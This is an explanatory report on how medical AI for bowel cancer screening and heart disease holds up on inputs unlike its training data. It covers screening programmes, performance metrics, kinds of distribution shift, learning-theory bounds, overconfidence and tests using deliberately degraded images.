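# How robust medical AI is to inputs unlike its training data: bowel cancer screening and cardiovascular disease

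## The screening tools and what counts as an unfamiliar input

Developers train medical AI by collecting colonoscopy videos, heart tracings or patient records, labelling each with the right answer, and adjusting a model until its outputs match those answers. Hospitals then use the model on new patients, who may be older or sicker than those in the training data, or may be examined with a different make of machine. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps working despite such differences. Robustness matters in bowel cancer screening and in the detection and prediction of heart disease, where doctors already use AI.

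### Bowel cancer screening in England

Every two years the NHS in England posts a home test kit to everyone aged 50 to 74. People send back a small stool sample, and a laboratory measures how much blood it contains, because cancers and polyps (small growths on the bowel lining) sometimes bleed. Almost 5.2 million people took part in the year to March 2025, and the programme found about 100 cancers a week, according to NHS England's *NHS urges people in their 50s to return bowel screening kits* (2026).

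The *Bowel cancer screening standards data report 2023-24* (2025) records that 1.76% of the 4.7 million invited people who completed the test in 2023–24 had enough blood in the sample to need more tests. A specialist practitioner checks that these people are fit for the next step, usually a colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a thin flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, watches the picture on a monitor and removes any polyps on the way. Pathologists then examine the removed tissue under a microscope.

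The stool test selects the patients on whom the software is used, so they are not a cross-section of people in their fifties and sixties. England is changing this selection by lowering the level of blood that triggers a referral from 120 to 80 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool, in stages up to March 2028, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026). Scotland has always used 80.

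Endoscopists look mainly for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer over time. Most adenomas bulge into the bowel and are fairly easy to see. Sessile serrated lesions (SSLs) are also precancerous but harder to spot, because they are often flat, pale, covered in mucus and without a clear edge. The family of polyps they belong to gives rise to an estimated 15–30% of bowel cancers, according to *Endoscopic Hallmarks of Sessile Serrated Lesions* (Mită, Martin and colleagues, 2026). This review of eleven studies found no single feature that identifies an SSL. The studies disagreed even about mucus, with one finding more of it on SSLs than on similar polyps and another finding less. This makes SSLs hard to identify, both for doctors and for models trained on images that doctors have labelled.

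### What the colonoscopy software does

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the live video, which can run at 50 frames a second. It passes each frame through a neural network, a model with a very large number of internal settings adjusted during training, which scores regions of the frame for how much they resemble a polyp. When a score passes a set threshold, the software draws a box on the monitor. In some products, the score must pass the threshold for several frames in a row before the box appears. The endoscopist then looks and decides whether anything is there.

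Once a polyp is in view, computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) estimates its type, typically an adenoma or a harmless hyperplastic polyp. A wrong CADx label can lead a doctor to leave an adenoma in place, whereas a false CADe box may take only a glance to dismiss. CADx can also remove a later check, because the *Bowel cancer screening programme standards* (2025) let endoscopists in England's programme identify some polyps by eye and discard them after removal without sending them to the laboratory. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and devices, listed ten CADe products in its 2026 guidance, four of which also offer CADx.

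### Tools for heart disease

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the small voltages that each heartbeat produces at the skin. A standard hospital ECG usually lasts ten seconds and uses ten electrodes to give twelve views of the electrical wave as it spreads through the heart muscle. A smartwatch gives one view. Doctors read the tracing for abnormal rhythms and signs of damage. An AI-ECG model takes the tracing as a series of numbers and returns a probability that the patient has, or will develop, a particular condition.

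One common target is low ejection fraction. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes out at each beat, normally more than half. A low value (studies use different cutoffs, often 35%, 40% or 50%) means the heart is pumping weakly and often means heart failure. Doctors confirm it with an ultrasound scan, and they can use the AI-ECG to choose who should have one. Because an ECG does not measure pumping, the model relies on associations between electrical patterns and ultrasound results in the patients it was trained on, and those associations could be weaker in other patients.

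AI stethoscopes record heart sounds through a microphone, and some also record a single-view ECG. They classify the recording, for example as containing a murmur that suggests a faulty valve. Risk scores instead use entries from a health record, such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and past diagnoses. They estimate the chance of a heart attack or stroke, often over ten years, and nobody can check the estimate until that period has passed.

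### How researchers score the tools

Suppose 1,000 people have an AI-ECG and 100 of them have a low ejection fraction. The model flags 90 of those 100, and also 90 of the 900 whose hearts pump normally.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the test flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the disease whom the test clears | 810 of 900, or 90% |
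| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of positive results that are correct | 90 of 180, or 50% |

All of these measures depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random person with the disease a higher score than a random person without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

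AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. Halving all of that model's probabilities would leave its AUROC unchanged but ruin its calibration.

Researchers score software that traces the outline of a polyp using Dice overlap, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's outline, divided by the sum of the two areas. Two outlines that each enclose 100 pixels and share 80 score 160/200, or 0.8.

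Sensitivity on video depends on how detections are counted. Clinical studies usually count a polyp as found if the software boxes it in at least one frame, according to *Assessing clinical efficacy of polyp detection models using open-access datasets*. This convention can hide many frames in which the software misses the polyp. Brand and colleagues (2022), whose test is summarised in *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, ran a 2020 version of GI Genius, a CADe product from Medtronic, on 111 complete videos from two German centres. It boxed all 118 polyps in at least one frame, a sensitivity of 100%, but its sensitivity per frame was 47.73%. It also produced about 101 false boxes per colonoscopy, most of which lasted one or two frames. Requiring a box to last six consecutive frames would have removed 86% of the false ones, but with any requirement longer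 than three frames the software began to miss polyps, especially flat ones.

Products differ in how many polyps they detect and how often they flag normal tissue. Papachrysos, Smedsrud and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software*, ran the same clips through three products in six settings. Sensitivity per polyp ranged from 84.9% to 98.7%, and the share of normal frames with a false box from 1.2% to 5.6%. The most sensitive setting also produced the most false boxes. Some of the researchers work for Augere Medical, whose product had the lowest sensitivity and, in one setting, the fewest false boxes. The clips all came from one Oslo hospital, and the team excluded those with more than a trace of blood, a view blurred or blocked for over half the clip, or a poorly cleaned bowel. These choices are reasonable for a fair comparison,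 but they also left out much of the footage that might have been unfamiliar to the software.

The number of false alarms per minute is closer to what the endoscopist experiences than the share of frames with a false box. At 5.6% of frames, false boxes would be on the screen for about 3.4 seconds of every minute spent looking at normal bowel, which could be one long alarm or dozens of flickers. Studies also use different rules for which flickers to count, so their totals per colonoscopy are hard to compare.

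Trials of CADe mostly report the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It was 60.0% in England's programme in 2023–24 and 23% among the Oslo patients. Much of that gap presumably comes from who was examined, since nearly all the English patients had tested positive for blood, while the Oslo patients had bowel symptoms or were due for a surveillance check.

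ADR depends on the endoscopist too, so in a study of CADe it measures the combined performance of doctor and software. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, followed about 3,000 colonoscopies in Seoul. Both systems had found every lesion when tested alone in the laboratory, but only one raised the ADR in the examination room. The ADR was 44.3% without software, 50.4% with the first system and 43.4% with the second. The second system had a false positive rate of 3.2%, against 0.6% for the first, and the researchers suspect that endoscopists stopped heeding it because it raised so many false alarms. That is plausible, although the two systems may have differed in other ways.

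Since April 2025, the official standard in England has counted most serrated polyps as well as adenomas. It is therefore no longer an adenoma detection rate (ADR), and English figures from that date onward need to be handled separately.

### Training distributions and how they shift

The training distribution is the range of patients, images or signals a model learned from, and how often each kind appeared. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that would be rare or absent in that distribution. Rare inputs count because a model will have learned little from a few examples, such as three SSLs among ten thousand polyps.

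Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. If x is the input (a video frame, an ECG) and y is the diagnosis, the training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which can be written as P(x) times P(y given x), or as P(y) times P(x given y). Each type of shift changes one of these factors.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but a given finding still means the same diagnosis. Withdrawing the camera faster during a colonoscopy is enough to cause it, because the speed changes how a polyp looks on screen but not whether it is a polyp. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* reviews an analysis of 100 polyps in which a CADe system recognised 85% in ordinary white light at normal speed and 67% at a faster speed. Under a colour-enhanced light mode, it recognised 89% and 75%. Cardiac examples include an ECG from another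 manufacturer's machine and one recorded during exercise instead of at rest.

Prevalence shift, also called label shift, is a change in P(y), how common the disease is among those tested, while each disease looks as it did before. England's new stool-test threshold should produce one. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) expects 35% more screening colonoscopies and about 11% more cancers found. Divide 1.11 by 1.35 and the number of cancers per colonoscopy falls by about 18%. Software that flags possible cancers would then be right less often when it raises a flag, even if nobody had touched the software. (The shift is unlikely to be pure, since people who bleed less may also have smaller growths.)

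For the heart, take the AI-ECG from the table out of a clinic where 10% of patients have a low ejection fraction and into a general practice where 1% do. The PPV follows from

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

If prevalence falls from 10% to 1% while sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, the share of flagged people who have the condition drops from 50% to about 8%. Of 1,000 people, the model now flags 9 of the 10 who have the condition and 99 of the 990 who do not. Doctors had a similar worry when smartwatches began to check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in wearers who were mostly young and at low risk. *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) cited early results from a large Apple Watch study in which follow-up with an ECG patch confirmed only 34% of the alerts. Low prevalence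 may not fully explain this result, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes and a patch worn later can miss a real case.

Concept shift is a change in P(y given x), so the same input now implies a different diagnosis. In colonoscopy it can arise in the pathology laboratory. *Histopathological Spectrum and Yield of Advanced Neoplasia in Opportunistic Colonoscopy* describes a Romanian centre that recorded no SSLs, because any it had removed were among 90 polyps reported as hyperplastic. Elsewhere SSLs made up 3.0% of polyp removals in one group of patients and 51.4% of lesions in another, a range too wide to explain easily by biology. Even specialist pathologists agree only moderately on which polyps are SSLs and which are hyperplastic. A CADx model trained on one laboratory's labels would therefore score badly against another laboratory's labels for the same images. Concept shift also affects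 cardiac risk scores as treatment improves. A score developed from records made before statins were common will overstate the risk that the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol carry today.

Real shifts rarely occur one at a time. *ADAPTOOD* (Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ECG model trained on young adults and then used on elderly patients whose ECGs were recorded with a different device. If the model's accuracy falls, the overall drop alone does not show how much is due to age and how much to the device.

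### From slightly shifted to far out

Shifts also differ in size. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) applies a widely used three-step scale to medical images. Covariate-shifted inputs look different from the training data but contain the same things. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data but differ in content that matters. Far-OOD inputs are of a completely different kind. One of the paper's test models learned to recognise surgical instruments in smoke-free video of gallbladder operations. For this model, frames with smoke count as covariate-shifted, other operations with other instruments as near-OOD, and pictures of bowel polyps as far-OOD.

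For a polyp detector, the same steps might be a new model of endoscope, then a bowel inflamed by colitis when the training videos showed no colitis, then footage of the stomach. For an AI-ECG, they might be a new recorder, then a patient with a rare congenital heart defect, then a pulse wave from a finger sensor. The most extreme inputs are often less worrying in practice, because staff would tend to notice that they had given the system the wrong kind of recording.

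Researchers draw the boundaries differently. Hong and colleagues, whose objection Gutbrod and colleagues discuss, point out that a model trained on X-rays may cope with a low-contrast X-ray but will probably do much worse on a CT scan. Yet a strict reading of the scale puts both in its mildest category, since the diagnoses have not changed. Hong and colleagues prefer to sort shifts into covariate, semantic and contextual ones. Gutbrod and colleagues keep the three steps but move an input to near-OOD when its context differs enough to make unreliable results likely. By that rule, a different type of brain MRI scan is only covariate-shifted, while a CT scan of the same patients is near-OOD. The rule is practical but a little circular, because the category now depends partly on how well the model is expected to do. Vavaroutas and colleagues drop the categories and measure severity on a continuous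 scale, by calculating a distance between the training ECGs and the new ones. Because one study's "near-OOD" may be another's "covariate-shifted", it is safer to compare studies by their inputs than by these labels.

### Three ways to fail

The most obvious failure is a drop in accuracy. The software misses more polyps or flags more healthy hearts, and anyone who compares its output with pathology or ultrasound results can see the drop.

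A model can also become poorly calibrated while still ranking patients well. Suppose a risk score gives a group of patients a 10% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, but only 5% of them have one in that time. The score may still put the patients in the right order, so its AUROC can stay high. But doctors often offer treatment above a fixed level of risk, so they would treat many people whose actual risk is well below it.

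The worst failure is a confident wrong answer, because nothing signals the error. Gutbrod and colleagues note that AI models often state high confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs even when the answer is entirely wrong. With computer-aided detection (CADe), there may be no sign of the failure, because the screen looks the same when the bowel is clear as when the software has missed a flat lesion. In principle the doctor is the safeguard, but Challen cites a 2003 study in which an older, rule-based program for reading ECGs swayed clinicians even when its advice was wrong.

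## Theory: why a model can fail on unfamiliar inputs

Before a hospital uses polyp-detection software, it would help to know how often the software will make mistakes on that hospital's patients. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a model can learn from a finite set of examples, gives an upper limit on that error, but the limit includes a number that the hospital cannot know in advance.

### A limit on the error at a new hospital

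Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the limit for models that give yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model labels each video frame as containing a polyp or not. Its developer trained it at hospital A and wants to use it at hospital B. Then

error at B ≤ error at A + ½ d(A, B) + λ.

The error at A is the share of frames that the model gets wrong in ordinary testing, so the developer already knows it.

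The divergence, d(A, B), measures how distinguishable the two hospitals' videos are to models of this kind. Two versions of the same network with different settings may disagree more often at one hospital than at the other. Half of d is the largest difference between the two disagreement rates for any such pair. If one pair disagrees on 1% of frames at A and 15% at B, and no other pair has a larger difference, half of d is 14 percentage points. Researchers can count disagreements without knowing which frames contain polyps. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that, in practice, they approximate the divergence by training another classifier to tell A's frames from B's. If that classifier does hardly better than guessing, the divergence is small.

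Vavaroutas and colleagues also needed no diagnoses to calculate the distance between old and new ECGs, but they did need a small set of labelled ECGs from the new setting to adapt their model.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the errors at A and B that any single model in the class could reach. It is small if polyps look much the same at both hospitals and experts label them the same way. It could be large for CADx. If B's pathologists report sessile serrated lesions as hyperplastic polyps, as those at the Romanian centre apparently did, no single model can match both hospitals' labels, even if the two sets of videos are indistinguishable and the divergence is zero.

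A hospital cannot work out λ from unlabelled video, because counting a model's errors at B requires the right answers at B. If it had those answers, it could measure the software's error directly and would not need the bound. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) describes a term in a related bound as one that nobody can estimate and that researchers assume to be low. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that if λ is large, training at A alone cannot be expected to produce a good model for B.

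To prove the bound, let h be the developer's model and h* the best joint model, which achieves λ. At B, h can be wrong only on frames where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher at B than at A, and at A they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So h's error at B is at most its error at A, plus ½ d, plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s errors at the two hospitals. If h's error at A is 4%, ½ d is 14 percentage points and λ is 3%, its error at B is at most 21%.

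Real calculations rarely come out so neatly. The divergence depends on the worst pair of models in the whole class, which may have nothing to do with the model in use. Estimating it from a finite number of frames also adds a penalty of

4 × √[(2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

where m is the number of frames from each hospital, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. For a V of one million, which is modest for a modern network, and 100,000 frames, the penalty is about 62. The theorem then guarantees an error below roughly 6,200%. Bringing the penalty under 10 percentage points would take some 83 billion independent frames, or more than fifty years of video at 50 frames a second. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) reports the same trouble with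 a range of such bounds. Even under favourable conditions, in tasks that included X-ray classification, terms that depend on sample size swamped everything else.

A tight bound could mislead too, because it applies to the average error over all frames. If 2% of frames contain a polyp, software that never draws a box has an error of only 2%.

### Cues that hold only in the training data

Two models can agree at one hospital and disagree at another if they rely on different cues. For example, if endoscopists at hospital A rinse the bowel wall around anything suspicious, one detector might respond to the shape of the polyp and another to the water. Both would score well on hospital A's videos, but the second would fail at a hospital with other habits. It would also work best on polyps that the endoscopist had already noticed and didn't need help finding.

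This example is invented, but the mechanism is common. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues called it shortcut learning, where a model relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. They argued that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of it. In a well-known medical case, Winkler and colleagues (2019) examined a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous.

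Chest X-rays often carry letters and other marks near their edges. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined three networks that give different weights, called attention, to different parts of an image. Each network had a component that concentrated on such marks instead of the lungs, in 62% to 88% of 200 images. This attention makes information about the marks available to the rest of the network, but it does not by itself establish that the marks change the diagnosis.

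A more direct test is to create the shortcut on purpose. In one experiment, *MIMM-X* (2025) selected training X-rays so that the patient's sex and age were correlated with fluid around the lungs, then reversed the correlation in the test images. Most of the methods it compared fell to about 50% accuracy, the level of chance. The paper's own method did best, at 70.4%, but it requires developers to specify the misleading cues in advance. That is feasible for sex and age, but few developers would think to list rinse water.

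Training a network to represent both hospitals' images in the same way is meant to reduce the problem by shrinking the divergence in the bound, but it can backfire. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that the training may align misleading cues, such as backgrounds or colours, instead of the features that matter. In its tests on non-medical images, some methods of this kind did worse than ordinary training.

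### Models with the same test score

A model can fit the training data better by using the surgical ink as a shortcut, and a model that ignored the ink would score worse on test images from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, called underspecification, in which a training procedure could produce many models with about the same test score. One of these models may rely on reliable cues, but the developer can't identify it from its test score.

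To measure how much this matters, the team repeated the same training with different random starting values. Fifty copies of a network for recognising everyday photographs averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Copies that were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs therefore differed much more on pixelated ones.

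The same happened with a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The team made ten versions that differed only in the random start of their final training stage. AUROC varied more between versions on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions had almost identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the team found that this difference was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). A similar experiment with a skin model gave weaker evidence. In one skin type, accuracy varied between versions more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but the team calls that analysis exploratory.

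For a hospital, this means that a good result at another site belongs to the particular version tested there. If the manufacturer retrains the software on the same data, the new version could behave differently on the hospital's endoscopes, even with an unchanged score on the manufacturer's test set. (Cardiovascular risk models with similar overall scores can also disagree about the same patient, as a later section describes.)

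### Why confidence is no safeguard

It would matter less if a model became unsure of itself on unfamiliar inputs. The mathematics of common models gives no reason to expect this. A logistic model, one of the simplest, computes a score s from the input and turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The score is proportional to the input's distance from the decision boundary, where p is 0.5. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. An input five times as far from the boundary has a score of 10, which gives a probability of 0.99995. The odds rise from about 7 to 1 to about 22,000 to 1 because the formula extends the same straight-line trend indefinitely, even if no training patient was anywhere near the second input.

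*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of neural networks can become almost certain of a diagnosis when an input is scaled far beyond the training data. A ReLU network consists of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores change linearly with the input. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the scores for different diagnoses grow at different rates. The gap between the top score and the rest then widens without limit, so the probability of the top diagnosis approaches 1. The theorem requires only that no two diagnoses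 have scores with identical slopes in that region, and identical slopes hardly ever occur in a normally trained network.

Two common remedies do not help. Dividing all scores by a constant makes the model less confident everywhere, but the model becomes just as certain again on inputs farther from the training data. Letting the model decline to answer when its confidence is low fails because its confidence on these inputs is high. The paper also proves that an older design, the radial basis function network, assigns nearly equal probability to every class on inputs far from the training data.

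The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not directly apply to images. Presumably it does not directly apply to ECGs either, since a recorder has a maximum voltage. Experiments show that models are often confident in wrong answers on real unfamiliar images, and the theorem makes this less surprising. Hein and colleagues also found that training networks to have low confidence on random noise made them less confident on other unrelated images, so the behaviour can be improved.

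### Whether software can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

An OOD detector would be another safeguard. It is hard to build because developers have plenty of familiar inputs to train it on but, by definition, few or no unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when detection is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if, given enough familiar examples, a method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error, whichever of the permitted kinds of unfamiliar input then appears.

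Detecting unfamiliar inputs is generally not learnable if some inputs could be either familiar or unfamiliar. A detector then has to balance missing unfamiliar inputs against wrongly flagging familiar ones. The right balance depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like and how common they are, which the training data don't show. For example, some sessile serrated lesions look just like hyperplastic polyps on screen. If a CADx model was trained only on adenomas and hyperplastic polyps, no method could flag every sessile serrated lesion without also flagging some hyperplastic polyps.

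Fang and colleagues showed that detecting unfamiliar inputs can remain impossible even when they do not overlap with familiar ones. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input that falls into a gap may be of a familiar kind that the examples missed or of a new kind. For standard fully connected networks, they proved that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital video meets that condition, since each frame has a fixed number of pixels and each pixel has a fixed number of possible values, but the number of possible frames is too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

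They also found cases where detection is learnable. If only a finite number of training distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can be close to the best for both the familiar inputs and every allowed kind of unfamiliar input. Detection is also learnable for images that differ clearly in both content and style, known as the far-OOD case. Overall, they advise against expecting one method to work everywhere.

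Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) were more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distribution, and asked which extra assumptions would then be enough to make OOD detection learnable.

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable in the relaxed sense? |
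|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not in general |
| At least a fixed distance separates them | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and one group's density varies smoothly | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) with a continuous spread | Yes |

With this relaxation, a developer cannot say beforehand how many examples will be enough. With a fixed distance or a smooth density, such a number exists if the familiar inputs lie within a region of known size, but it could be enormous. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on standard benchmarks because those datasets happen to have properties like these. Footage of the stomach is probably far enough from familiar bowel footage to meet the distance condition, but an unusually flat polyp, which is the more dangerous input, may not be.

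Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would miss some of a model's mistakes, because a model can also fail on familiar inputs. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested a network that outlines organs and tumours in scans. The network outlined some scans unlike its training data well and failed on some familiar ones. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, note that OOD detectors struggle with subtle errors on ordinary chest X-rays.

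### When accuracy carries over

These results describe what can go wrong, but models often do better in practice. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on old and new data, including everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but the models that did best on the old data also did best on the new. This relationship was closer than the theory of Ben-David and others would suggest. If it held for medical tools, a hospital could choose the product with the best test score and be fairly sure it was the best one for its own patients.

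The medical evidence is less reassuring. Miller and colleagues themselves found a weaker relationship in Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, then found cases in the same collection where the relationship reverses. They took ten networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten rounds. In nearly all of them, further training raised accuracy on the familiar data slightly and lowered it on the unfamiliar data. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and plotted only the models trained for ten rounds. This may be why earlier studies missed it. The reversal was much clearer in models that the team had deliberately trained to rely on different features, which few developers would build. Still,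 four of five further datasets, most of them non-medical, showed some reversal under ordinary training methods.

Wrong labels are one possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading cue. When the labels were correct, models that were more accurate on old data were also more accurate on new data. When many labels were wrong and the models had memorised them all, those more accurate on old data were less accurate on new data. Stopping the training earlier kept the relationship positive, though weaker.

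They also proved, for a simple linear model, how memorising noise can do this. Suppose the model has given some weight to n irrelevant features, and a shift pushes those features against their weights. For an input that the model classified as positive before the shift, the chance of flipping the answer is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the irrelevant features, γ is the strength of the push, σ is its randomness, and C is the highest score the model gives. Take τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1. The guaranteed chance is 12% with 25 irrelevant features and 99.97% with 100. In the team's experiments, larger noisy datasets led models to use more irrelevant features, so more data improved performance on familiar inputs but worsened it on unfamiliar ones. Polyp labels are also noisy, because pathologists often disagree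 about serrated lesions. But the satellite experiment gave each label a 50% chance of corruption, far more than one would expect in a medical dataset. In a test on coloured digits with little noise, the team saw no reversal.

A model can also rank X-rays well at a new hospital but miss nearly all cases of a condition at its old threshold. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested a model trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health on X-rays from Stanford. Its average AUROC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But with the original thresholds, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUROC for that finding was still above 0.82. Sensitivity rose for some other findings.

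### Predicting how a particular tool will do

Theory gives its most precise prediction when only the prevalence of the disease changes, because the formula for positive predictive value then gives the new share of correct alarms. For other shifts, theory can only identify grounds for concern. A hospital can compare its own unlabelled videos or ECGs with the training data, and researchers have tried this with colonoscopies from Israel and Japan. If the data match closely and the labelling practice is the same, a large rise in average error is unlikely. Error may not rise even when the match is poor, because the bound is only an upper limit and a new endoscope may change the colours without hiding any polyps.

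A hospital can estimate how often a particular product misses polyps in its own patients by running a modest local test, but not from the results in this section alone. If the software detects 270 of 300 polyps in the test, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 93%. This estimate applies to the kinds of polyp included in the test. If only two of the 300 are serrated lesions, the hospital still knows almost nothing about how well the software detects that type. If endoscopists found all 300 without the software, the hospital knows little about how well it detects polyps that endoscopists miss.

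## Laboratory tests with deliberately degraded images and signals

In laboratory tests, researchers take images or ECGs whose correct answers they already know, degrade them by a controlled amount and run the model again. The patients, polyps and labels stay the same, so any fall in performance must come from the degradation. A test on a hospital's own patients also gives an error rate, but researchers cannot easily separate the effect of blurred pictures from the effect of different polyps.

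### How a corruption test works

Scheeve, Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Image Quality Affect Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps?*, used this design on CADx networks that distinguish adenomas from hyperplastic polyps. They collected 539 white-light images of 513 polyps from four Dutch hospitals, trained five standard networks on some of them and kept the rest for testing. They then degraded the test images with three kinds of noise, two kinds of blur and changes in contrast. To reduce the contrast, they blended each image with plain grey:

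new image = l × original + (1 − l) × grey.

At l = 1 the image is unchanged, at l = 0.5 it has half its contrast, and at l = 0 it is uniformly grey. The team measured AUROC at each step and plotted it against severity.

All five networks got worse as noise and blur increased, and blur from poor focus did more damage than blur from movement. Moderate changes in contrast did surprisingly little harm. AlexNet, the simplest of the five, did no better than guessing at even the mildest noise level, which added random values with a standard deviation of 0.1, apparently on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That is stronger than the most severe noise in *Stage-Aware Swin-Enhanced nnU-Net v2 for Robust Polyp Segmentation* (Bai and Liu, 2026), which had a standard deviation of 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale.

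Many studies use five levels of severity, a convention that *MedMNIST-C* (2024), a collection of degraded medical images, takes from earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues. Researchers must still decide how degraded an image at level five should look. A team in Eindhoven and Amsterdam calibrated its levels to clinical practice. Levels up to two match the image quality of expert centres, levels up to five are still realistic, and levels eight to ten are extreme, according to the team's code page (TUE-ARIA, *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Automated Cancer Detection in Endoscopy*).

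Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, estimated the strength of the noise in wearable ECG recordings that experts had judged unusable. They added noise of that strength to about 16.5% of their hospital ECGs, to match the share of unusable stretches in their wearable test data.

Many studies omit the severity curve. *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views*, a paper on heart ultrasound, points out that without one nobody knows how poor an image can get before the model becomes unsafe.

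### Degraded colonoscopy images

In the broadest of these endoscopy tests, *Robustness evaluation of deep neural networks for endoscopic image analysis* (2024), Jaspers, Boers and colleagues in Eindhoven and Amsterdam used their calibrated levels to degrade two public and two in-house sets of images with faults such as motion blur and poor lighting. Within the clinically realistic range, performance fell by 11.6% (±1.5), or by 7.7% (±2.03) with more advanced architectures and pretraining on unlabelled endoscopic images. The improved networks also did best on 342 real images of lower quality, which suggests that the benefit extends beyond artificial faults. The abstract does not specify the performance measure, so the first figure does not mean that the software missed 11.6% more polyps.

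A hospital's equipment settings can also change the image, even when nothing is faulty. Endoscopy processors sharpen the image before it reaches the monitor, and technicians usually choose the setting once and leave it. Jong, Kusters and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of standard enhancement settings of endoscopy systems*, used software that recreates the same image at each of 16 settings on an Olympus processor. A hospital could be using any of these settings today, so the researchers did not have to guess how severe a realistic change would be.

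The team trained a CADx system on images taken at two moderate settings. On the original test images, its sensitivity for precancerous polyps was 79% and its specificity 63%. Across the 16 settings, sensitivity ranged from 78% to 85% and specificity from 45% to 63%, so at the worst setting for specificity the system labelled more than half of the harmless polyps as precancerous. The test set included about a fifth of the 542 images of harmless polyps, so the 18-point range in specificity amounts to about 20 images. The same images were used at every setting, so a different mix of polyps cannot explain the range.

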